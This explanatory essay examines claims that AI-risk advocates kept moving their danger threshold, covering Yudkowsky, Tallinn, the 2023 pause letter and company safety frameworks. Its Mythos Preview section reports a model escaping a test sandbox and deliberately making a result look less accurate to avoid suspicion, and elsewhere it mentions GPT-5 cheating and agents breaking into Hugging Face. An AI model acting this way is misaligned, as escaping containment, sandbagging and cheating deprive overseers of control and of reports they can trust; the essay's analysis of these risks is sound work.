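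Under this version, both sides know what to look for. If AIs become able to take over before they become able to hide, people will see smaller failures first, as the alignment researcher expects. If they learn to hide long before they can win, their good behaviour will be little evidence of safety for a long time. The recent record fits the more hopeful case a little better, since METR caught GPT-5 cheating and people found out that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But nobody can count any cases that went unnoticed.

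The argument also assumes that scheming AIs are more or less allied, so that none gives the others away. The alignment researcher doubts this, because a model would have to care about taking over, identify with models that don't exist yet, and be willing to wait for them. The researcher expects any tendency towards covert action to grow or shrink gradually from model to model, where people can observe it. If superintelligence needs a method quite unlike today's, the researcher says, we should expect it later and worry less about present systems.

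Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that fast gains in ability seemed likely and might break many safeguards at about the same time. If progress stays gradual, he was wrong about that part of his case. But he listed the need to succeed on the first critical try as a separate item, so the proponents didn't invent it to escape this objection.

Gradual progress may also change the odds of a takeover. In the comments on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, readers discussed what would follow if researchers had three years to work on near-human AI before it became clearly superintelligent. One commenter thought a takeover would then be about three times less likely. That is one person's guess, but it is reasonable to treat the objection as a reason to lower the estimate of the danger, not to dismiss the danger.

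### Predicting the end without the path

When critics ask for nearer-term predictions, Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, and this is plainly true of some things. Take a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute, an example that a participant offered Barnett in 2024. The chance that it is still intact after t minutes is

(1/2)^t

An atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of surviving the first minute and about a one in a billion billion chance of surviving an hour. Nobody can predict the second in which it will decay, but it is practically certain to decay within the hour, because physicists have measured the half-life and decay is the only possible outcome.

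Another participant said that Leonardo da Vinci guessed centuries ahead that people would fly, since birds do. Early designers got the details wrong by giving their machines wings like a bird's. By the same reasoning, a mind cleverer than ours is probably possible, since nothing suggests that human brains are the limit. But this argument is only about whether such a mind can exist, so it doesn't establish how likely one would be to kill us.

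Barnett complained that he had never seen Yudkowsky give a reasonable defence of the idea for this case. He objected that the chess comparison assumes only two players, and he asked whether an advanced AI would want to win at all. He also asked what winning would mean, since an AI that ends up with more resources than we have is very different from one that kills everybody.

The proponents do have a possible counterpart to the half-life, which Yudkowsky calls instrumental convergence in an introduction that MIRI later added to *AGI Ruin*. The idea is that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources, improve itself and show no sign of bad intentions until it is nearly certain to win. If this is right, AIs with very different goals would reach the same outcome, and people could predict it without knowing the steps that lead there.

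However, the argument applies only to AIs that pursue some goal above everything else. Whether training produces such AIs is a question about the path to the endpoint, and researchers can at least partly investigate it in current models. Yudkowsky's defence of the endpoint therefore commits him to some expectations about the stages before it. He allowed for this in 2022 by writing that much of an AI's reasoning against being shut down or corrected might first appear only at high levels of intelligence. That may be true, but it again makes the claim impossible to check with present tests.

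### No warning of when the level is near

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings a bigger reward, nobody can see where the ladder ends, and the top rung explodes and kills everyone. The analogy is consistent with any number of safe rungs, so a climber can't use it to work out whether the top is one rung away or fifty. The alignment researcher thinks our experience with AI so far gives no sign that we are on such a ladder.

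The abilities that Yudkowsky listed in 2022 and 2023 could serve as partial markers, because several of them come in degrees. OpenAI's estimate of how often its agents succeed on its own research tasks crudely indicates how close AI is to writing the next AI. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can already get into other people's computers, which is part of his hacking example, though they didn't build anything smarter than themselves there. Yudkowsky never said how much of any ability would be too much, so a government can't tell from either fact that the time has come to stop. He also warned that an AI which understands its situation may deceive people about how smart it is, which could make the measurements fail when they are most needed.

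A reader of Alexander's essay warned in a comment on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, "Without a clear point-of-worry, a lot of the concern will seem misguided." The reader proposed giving an AI medical data up to about 2018 and information about a new virus, then seeing whether it comes up with something like an mRNA vaccine. Anybody could run this test, and the reader named it in advance, though it may not be a good test of danger, and the reader thought such an AI would do more good than harm. Alexander similarly wanted OpenAI, which had promised to stop competing in certain circumstances, to say more firmly what would activate its promises, "to prevent goalpost-moving later".

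The alignment researcher asked whether any evidence from current AIs would change Yudkowsky's expectations. A worried commenter said their own expectations would change if models failed close to 0% of the time on safety tests within their abilities, almost never deleting a user's code, lying in their written reasoning or wrongly refusing a request. A full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards, would also change the commenter's expectations substantially, though probably not their overall view. Another participant who worries about AI cautioned against the first condition, because if a company aims to drive a failure rate down to zero, any fall in the rate will look like progress.

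## Which models were named in warnings, 2019 to 2026

Critics who say that the danger is always one model ahead seldom quote a dated warning about any model. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, told a conference panel that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Soon afterward, around the start of 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who sides with the proponents collected five published versions of this complaint and found no failed prediction quoted in any of them. Some of the critics instead pointed to calls for regulation, treating a request for rules at some level of ability as a prediction of disaster at that level.

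The original wording of most of the warnings is easy to find. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains why the company was holding GPT-2 back, and its *GPT-4 System Card* reports on that model's safety tests. In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, and TIME published an article by Yudkowsky. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime funder of work on AI risk, gave his own estimate the following month in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The most recent case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which The Decoder compares with GPT-2 in the title of its news report, *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

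None of these sources contains a flat forecast that a named model would end the world.

| Date | Who | Model | Claim | Kind of harm | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | "we are not releasing the trained model", for fear of "malicious applications" | Misuse | Precaution |
| March 2023 | OpenAI, on an outside test | GPT-4 | "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources unaided | Loss of control | Precaution (a test) |
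| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute and signatories | Anything "more powerful than GPT-4" | Laboratories should "immediately pause for at least 6 months" | Misuse, job losses and loss of control | Policy line |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky in TIME | GPT-5 | Nobody could then justifiably say "probably not self-aware" | Mistreating a conscious AI, and not knowing what one has built | Forecast, if GPT-5 was as big a step as GPT-4 |
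| March 2023 | Yudkowsky in TIME | None ("a too-powerful AI") | Everyone on Earth "dies shortly thereafter" | Loss of control | Forecast, conditional on ability |
| April 2023 | Tallinn on The Cognitive Revolution | Each tenfold rise in training compute | "1 to 50% per generation" | "Life ending disaster" | Probability |
| April 2023 | Tallinn on The Cognitive Revolution | GPT-4 | It would have been "unreasonable" to put the risk below 1% | The same | Probability, given after release |
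| April 2023 | Tallinn on The Cognitive Revolution | GPT-6 | In the hands of a destructive user, "you might not be safe at all anymore" | Misuse, possibly ending in loss of control | Forecast, with a "might" |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, as The Decoder reports | Claude Mythos Preview | It found serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser", so only chosen partners get it | Mainly misuse | Precaution |

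### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it published only a much smaller version of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. The company warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce faked or abusive posts and spam. The warning was not about an AI taking control. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

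OpenAI's GPT-2 post does not contain the phrase people remember, "too dangerous to release". *OpenAI*, an essay in The Gradient urging the company to publish the model, links those words to a "flurry of media coverage" about AI research in general. Seven years later, The Decoder still wrote that OpenAI had "declared" GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Someone who knows only the phrase could easily think OpenAI had feared something much worse than spam.

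In February 2019, the digital rights organisation EFF warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. It took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2.

OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It published a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May 2019 and the full model that November. Partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

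Critics can fairly call OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 a false alarm, at least for that year, but it doesn't fit the claim that the danger threshold keeps moving. OpenAI named the model, listed the harms it feared, set a time to reassess, and published the model when those harms had not appeared. Critics want people who warn of extinction to do much the same.

### What an outside group tested in GPT-4

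Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit then led by Paul Christiano, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The test concerned loss of control, because people would struggle to shut down an AI that could do both. OpenAI described the risk as speculative but possible in sufficiently advanced systems, and concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of doing this on its own.

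"Probably" was the right word, because ARC had tested early versions of the model and could not give them extra training for the task. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that "a reliable judgement" would require ARC to test the final version and do its own extra training. The company released GPT-4 without waiting for those experiments.

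People don't usually test for something they consider impossible, so the exercise shows that OpenAI and ARC thought the chance worth checking. That is a much weaker claim than predicting disaster. The exercise is also more useful to critics than most warnings, because the testers named an ability and a model and reported what they found.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so testing after that would have been too late if the danger had arisen during training. Tallinn said in his interview that he would like to replace "blind" training runs with ones in which developers test the model at every step.

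### The letter that drew a line at GPT-4

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They worried about propaganda, job losses and "loss of control of our civilization", but didn't claim that the next model would cause any of these. They argued that developers should have to show that a powerful system's risks were manageable before building it, and that nobody was doing so.

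The signatories also disagreed about what AI was likely to do. Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, signed the letter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that language models are less capable than they look, also signed, as did Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, but a signature is weak evidence of what any of these people expected from GPT-5.

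Tallinn, who helped draft the letter, said its threshold fell where it did because laboratories kept agreeing that they should slow down at some point but never said when. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signatories quoted this and added, "That point is now."

The drafters chose six months for a similar reason. They added and removed the number several times, and finally kept it because refusing six months would show that laboratories would not accept even a short pause. If laboratories refused an indefinite pause, people could still say they would have accepted a short one.

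The drafters chose the model and the length of the pause to help coordination, not because they had calculated that AI becomes deadly just above GPT-4. Still, a reader who saw thousands of people ask for a halt before the next model could understandably have taken the request as a forecast that the next model would be deadly. In an online discussion around that time, one participant complained about the effort to stop a model that would be "slightly better than GPT-4" and offered to bet any amount of money that GPT-5 wouldn't kill us all.

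Many signatories would probably have agreed that GPT-5 was unlikely to kill everyone, but some thought the chance was far too high to accept. The letter doesn't include their estimates.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about GPT-5

Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that it understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

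In the article, he mentions GPT-5 in an aside about consciousness, after saying that none of the danger depends on whether AIs are conscious. He thought GPT-4 was probably only imitating talk of self-awareness from its training data. If GPT-5 turned out to be as big a step as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, he wrote, nobody would be able to say that it was probably only imitating.

The GPT-5 aside does have some connection with danger, since Yudkowsky adds that people who can't tell whether they are creating a self-aware AI have no idea what they are doing, "and that is dangerous and you should stop". This argument rests on people's ignorance of what they are creating, and it would apply to any sufficiently large step. Yudkowsky did want people to stop before GPT-5, but critics who quote the passage as a prediction of extinction have misread it.

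When Yudkowsky predicts extinction, he names an ability, "smarter-than-human intelligence", but no model. He also writes that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when" and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. If he is right, he had no basis for calling GPT-5 either deadly or safe.

The article comes close to giving a date. Yudkowsky quotes an email from his partner, whose daughter Nina had just lost a tooth, and writes of the grief of "thinking she's not going to get a chance to grow up". Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so a child of that age in 2023 would grow up in about 2035. The passage isn't a formal forecast, but it gives a rough idea of how soon he expected the end, and events up to November 2026 don't contradict it.

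### Tallinn's price for each generation

Tallinn went further than any of them by giving numbers. The Cognitive Revolution recorded his interview four weeks and a day after GPT-4's release, or about 12 April 2023. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked for the odds of a serious catastrophe in the next two, five or ten years. Tallinn instead put the chance of a "life ending disaster" at 1 to 50% for each generation of models, counting a generation as a tenfold rise in training compute.

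To get a single figure, he took the geometric mean of the two ends of his range:

√(1% × 50%) ≈ 7%

The ordinary average would be about 25%. The geometric mean suits a range whose top is fifty times its bottom, because it is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top. The resulting 7% is a midpoint of Tallinn's uncertainty, and he did not claim to have measured anything.

He thought that each tenfold rise was taking 6 to 18 months, and that compute would allow perhaps five or six more. At that point, he said, "we are more likely dead than not". Six rounds at exactly 7% give a little over a one-in-three chance of death, so he was either speaking loosely or thinking of the higher part of his range.

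Labenz then asked whether the world had just survived a 7% risk by training GPT-4. Tallinn admitted that hindsight made him want to say no. But asked whether he would have put the risk below 1%, he answered his own question with "probably not". He thought a lower estimate would have been unreasonable for someone who, like him, knew what GPT-3 could do and couldn't watch GPT-4's training closely. Labenz, who had tried GPT-4 six months before, couldn't really argue with this.

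The critics' best evidence is a remark about GPT-4. When millions of people were already using the model without disaster, an influential proponent said that it had carried at least a 1% chance of ending life on Earth. He said so after the release, in answer to a question, so the remark doesn't show that he warned against GPT-4 beforehand. GPT-4's harmlessness doesn't refute his estimate, since something with a 1% chance usually doesn't happen. A long run of harmless generations would count much more strongly against an estimate of 50% than against one of 1%.

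Tallinn also believes in a danger threshold defined by ability. When asked which one worried him most, he chose the point at which AIs can develop new AIs better than any human researcher, after which "good luck humanity". This fits with his percentages, since anyone who thinks there is a threshold but doesn't know where it is has to allow some chance that the next generation will cross it. Many proponents don't mention this chance when they reply that they never tied the danger to a model.

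Tallinn did name one future model, GPT-6. In the weeks before the interview, programmers had begun running language models in a loop so that the models could pursue a goal over many steps, and someone had used this method to build ChaosGPT, an agent with destructive aims. Tallinn saw some good in this, because society could learn from weak agents how bad things might get. But with GPT-6 in place of the current model, he said, "you might not be safe at all anymore".

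GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and no catastrophe had followed by November. Tallinn had said "might", he was talking about a malicious user, and he presumably meant GPT-6 as shorthand for a much stronger model, since not even GPT-5 existed yet. OpenAI also puts safeguards on its released models that the makers of a ChaosGPT would want to remove. Still, Tallinn gave a warning about a named model more than three years before its release. Critics can cite it to show that not every proponent spoke only of abilities, but it doesn't show that a prediction failed.

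### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 looked familiar, partly because some of the same people were involved. OpenAI's 2019 post lists Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark among its authors, and all three later helped found Anthropic. Tallinn is also an investor in Anthropic, though he says he invests in AI laboratories to have some influence over them.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work on computer security. More than forty other organisations got access to check and secure important software. The company said that models of this class should become widely available later, after it had tested new safeguards on a less dangerous model. OpenAI had also held back GPT-2 for a time.

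Simon Willison, a software developer who comments widely on AI, wrote that saying a model is too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but that he expected the caution to be justified this time. He would have liked the project to include OpenAI, whose GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws.

Anthropic offered much more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. According to The Decoder, the company reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, and an automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system,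 and wrote a working attack for it unaided.

The company also compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of known flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 took complete control of one fully patched program, and Mythos Preview took complete control of ten.

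These figures come from Anthropic, which profits from the model's reputation. But the software's maintainers can confirm or deny the named bugs, and EFF had found such checkable facts missing in 2019. People outside Anthropic had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong or low quality, but that this had changed suddenly about a month before he spoke. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Both were talking about AI tools in general, so their remarks support the claim that such a model was likely by then, but are weaker evidence of how far Mythos Preview surpassed the others.

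The danger from Mythos Preview was mostly, but not entirely, misuse. Anthropic reported that during internal use an earlier version of the model got out of a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. In another case the model came across an answer by a forbidden route, then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. The company wrote that the final version did such things less often than earlier models, but that the consequences were worse when it did because it was more capable. It considered the risks manageable. Anthropic's decision didn't rest on a warning of extinction, so critics would need to find such a warning elsewhere before counting Mythos Preview among the false alarms about extinction.

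### The search for a failed prediction

The forum writer who noticed the missing quotations then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that events had since refuted. No reply contained one. The writer admitted that the search was limited, since fewer than ten thousand people saw the request and most of the writer's followers already sided with the proponents.

In 2023, The Future Society, a non-profit, published a report that put models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a class that could threaten human existence if badly misaligned. The group wanted developers to stop work on such models, or even withdraw them, if they couldn't prove the models trustworthy. Meta released Llama 2, which was above the lower limit, that summer. The writer called the limit a mistake but insisted that proposing strict rules is not the same as making a prediction.

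The clearest case involves the protest group StopAI. According to one reply, its website once claimed that every model trained with more than 10²³ operations risked a sudden leap in ability and human extinction, and demanded that those models be deleted. The site reportedly dropped the claim later. The writer couldn't confirm this but wasn't surprised, and asked critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

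A researcher's team had set up an experiment in which a model tried to escape. In the comments, the researcher complained that a popular Twitter account that posts alarming AI memes had made this sound like an escape in the wild. Another commenter replied that the account had nearly quoted the researcher's own words.

The writer's standard, a specific prediction that has since proved false, is hard to meet. A few uneventful years can't disprove a probability or a long-range forecast. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, expected AI smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast a failure before 2043. Tallinn's interview would not have met the standard either, although it would have helped the critics more than anything the writer received.

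The writer did accept a deadline of about ten years, or around 2035, for the movement as a whole. The writer concedes that if no AI able to take power from humanity has appeared by then, it will be fair to say that the people who worry about AI have cried wolf.

### Which versions of the charge and the reply hold up

Yudkowsky and the open letter's drafters did not call a succession of models deadly. If StopAI did, it spoke for a small part of the movement. Critics who accuse the movement of calling one model after another deadly usually cite GPT-2, where the fear was misuse, or the open letter, whose drafters chose GPT-4 because they wanted the pause to start immediately. The latest warnings are no better evidence for the charge. In 2026, Christiano forecast a possible disaster within six months but named no model. OpenAI did name a model when it rated Astra "Critical", but the rating concerns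 Astra's skill at hacking.

A milder criticism is fair. Several proponents asked for limits at or below the level of models that people were already using safely, so it is understandable if the public took this as a sign that disaster was near. The Future Society's limit was already out of date when it was published. The forum writer thinks proponents should explain, each time they propose a strict rule, that it guards against a possible danger, and this would have helped in 2023.

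Critics are also right that Yudkowsky named no measurable level. The Future Society did, and reportedly so did StopAI, but both levels started at an amount of training compute that existing models had already passed. Yudkowsky wrote that he named none because a laboratory could cross the threshold without noticing. If so, proponents can't use the ability threshold to explain, before a release, why the next model will be harmless, and can only say afterwards that it evidently fell short.

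The proponents' reply is accurate for Yudkowsky's predictions of extinction. It is wrong if it means that no proponent ever estimated the risk from a particular generation of models, because Tallinn did so for every generation and put the risk from GPT-4 at least at 1%. His answer was also more informative, because the error in estimates made before each generation can be measured without waiting for an AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

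## Danger levels that AI companies wrote down in advance

Unlike Yudkowsky, several AI companies have written down which abilities would make them treat a future model as dangerous, and what they would then do about it. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it, in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with such a policy, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

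The companies' danger levels differ from the danger threshold in the proponents' argument. Most of them concern misuse, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, and a model can reach such a level without being able to overpower humanity. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Human extinction would be perhaps a million times worse than a harm that just meets that definition.

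### How OpenAI defines High and Critical

Under the second edition of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the acceleration of AI research). It rates a model High if the model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

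In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can do all the engineering for a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

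Self-improvement is closest to the proponents' concern, because Yudkowsky and Tallinn both worried most about an AI that could build better AIs. OpenAI would call a model Critical in this category if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI fears that its oversight might then fail to keep up, and that people might lose control of the AI.

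A High model generally needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards for a Critical model.

### What OpenAI did when its models reached them

OpenAI first used this edition for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and judged that neither was High in any category. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could act on the web, as High in biology. It did so as a precaution, without firm proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It released the model with the safeguards it had promised for that level.

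Cybersecurity followed the same pattern. Bloomberg Government reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, again as a precaution. It says it has strengthened its safeguards against misuse with each release since.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators from May 2026, explains that the company has treated models as over a danger level when it couldn't rule this out. This is sensibly cautious, but it makes the declarations hard to learn from. If a model is rated High only as a precaution and nothing terrible happens, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have had the dangerous ability.

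The evidence for the declaration about GPT-6 Astra is stronger. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company was also reacting to the break-in at Hugging Face, so the framework was not the only reason for the pause.

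OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in that test. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

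Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release. The company limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch the rest.

OpenAI did not raise the Critical level as Astra approached it. Its September 2026 definition is almost word for word the one from April 2025. The published examples come mainly from browsers and one operating system, so if anything the company interpreted "many" broadly when it decided that Astra could attack many critical systems.

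Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when Astra reached the Critical level. If that was on 1 September, OpenAI had already specified safeguards and had nothing to halt. But the company usually treats a level as reached when it can't rule it out, which would make the date 7 August, and after that date it stopped only some of the work on Astra. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, yet on 18 August it was still promising to do so. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter ailabwatch had objected to the 2025 edition because OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical models, and OpenAI ended up working out much of that response while it was building Astra.

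OpenAI has since become stricter in some ways. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes training its most advanced models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. But a Critical rating doesn't prevent a release. On 5 November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had given the model, which was built for hacking, to a few vetted customers.

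### Anthropic's levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally linked each level of model ability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what much stronger models would need. In May 2025 it began using the ASL-3 safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons.

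In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports that come with its models, Anthropic uses two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The CB-1 decision was not clear-cut. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The same tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to measure the risk, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they end.

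The CB-2 decision is the better example for critics. In 2025 Anthropic added a level for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes. It revised its level for new weapons on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the level at a model that can replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

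On 9 June, two weeks after the revision, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5. The company reported that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Under the 2025 wording, the model would at least have come close to the threshold. The new standard of replacing a world-leading specialist looks higher than the 2025 standard of substantial help, though it may also better describe what makes new weapons hard to develop.

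Anthropic also changed its danger level for AI research. Until February 2026, one of its levels was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. The level now requires either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains.

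Anthropic still did the work that the old level required. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the level, and it published that report for Opus 4.6. The new policy also has a loss-of-control level for AIs that could plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely. That level could apply well before an AI replaces a research staff.

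### What changed between editions

A company can change a danger level, the evidence it needs before declaring that level reached, or what it has promised to do at that point. Critics usually talk about the first.

| Date | Company | Change | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests models every six months instead of every three | Evidence, looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Adds a level for help to state weapons programmes | Level, stricter |
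| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion, and stops setting levels for self-copying and nuclear weapons | Level, removed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Response, looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Response, looser |
| July 2025 onwards | OpenAI | Treats a level as reached if it can't rule it out | Evidence, stricter |
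| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces entry-level research work with the work of a whole research staff | Level, higher |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause | Response, looser |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrites the level for new weapons | Level, apparently higher |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI | Adds monitoring, isolation and safety reviews | Response, stricter |

OpenAI's April 2025 change affected the abilities that matter most to the proponents. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had included model autonomy, which covered an AI's ability to copy itself and gather resources. ARC had tested GPT-4 for this ability. In 2025 OpenAI moved it to a list of subjects for further research, which have no High or Critical levels, because it considered its account of the danger too immature. OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators includes levels for loss of control,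 which the company calls "exploratory". At the top level, people can't reliably tell whether the model is evading their control.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. The first edition rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Yudkowsky had included manipulating people in his 2022 list of dangerous abilities. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that society had to deal with much of the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had a part to play but did not think this excused OpenAI.

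The first edition also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they had made no difference to its decisions. Mowshowitz replied in the LessWrong version of his essay that the dropped levels helped people think about how dangerous different models were. If a company publishes only High and Critical levels, outsiders can't easily see a model getting closer to High, and critics want that kind of warning.

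### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

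Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" for the change.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Telling whether a model had reached a level had proved much harder than it expected, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. It said American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it would need later were beyond any single company, and it cited a report from the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful companies paused and others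 didn't, the least careful would set the pace.

Uncertainty about whether a model has reached a level doesn't justify dropping the pause, because a company that is unsure could stop early, just as Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards early. Competition is a better reason. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, but it still hoped then that governments would see the danger and coordinate by the time models reached the higher levels.

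A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled conversations in which Anthropic employees said only that they would revise the policy as they learned more, and none said it depended on other companies adopting something similar. The commenter called the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

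In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate. It has since delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it says had nothing to do with any safety incident. But being free to pause is much weaker than promising to, and it gives outsiders no commitment to check the company against.

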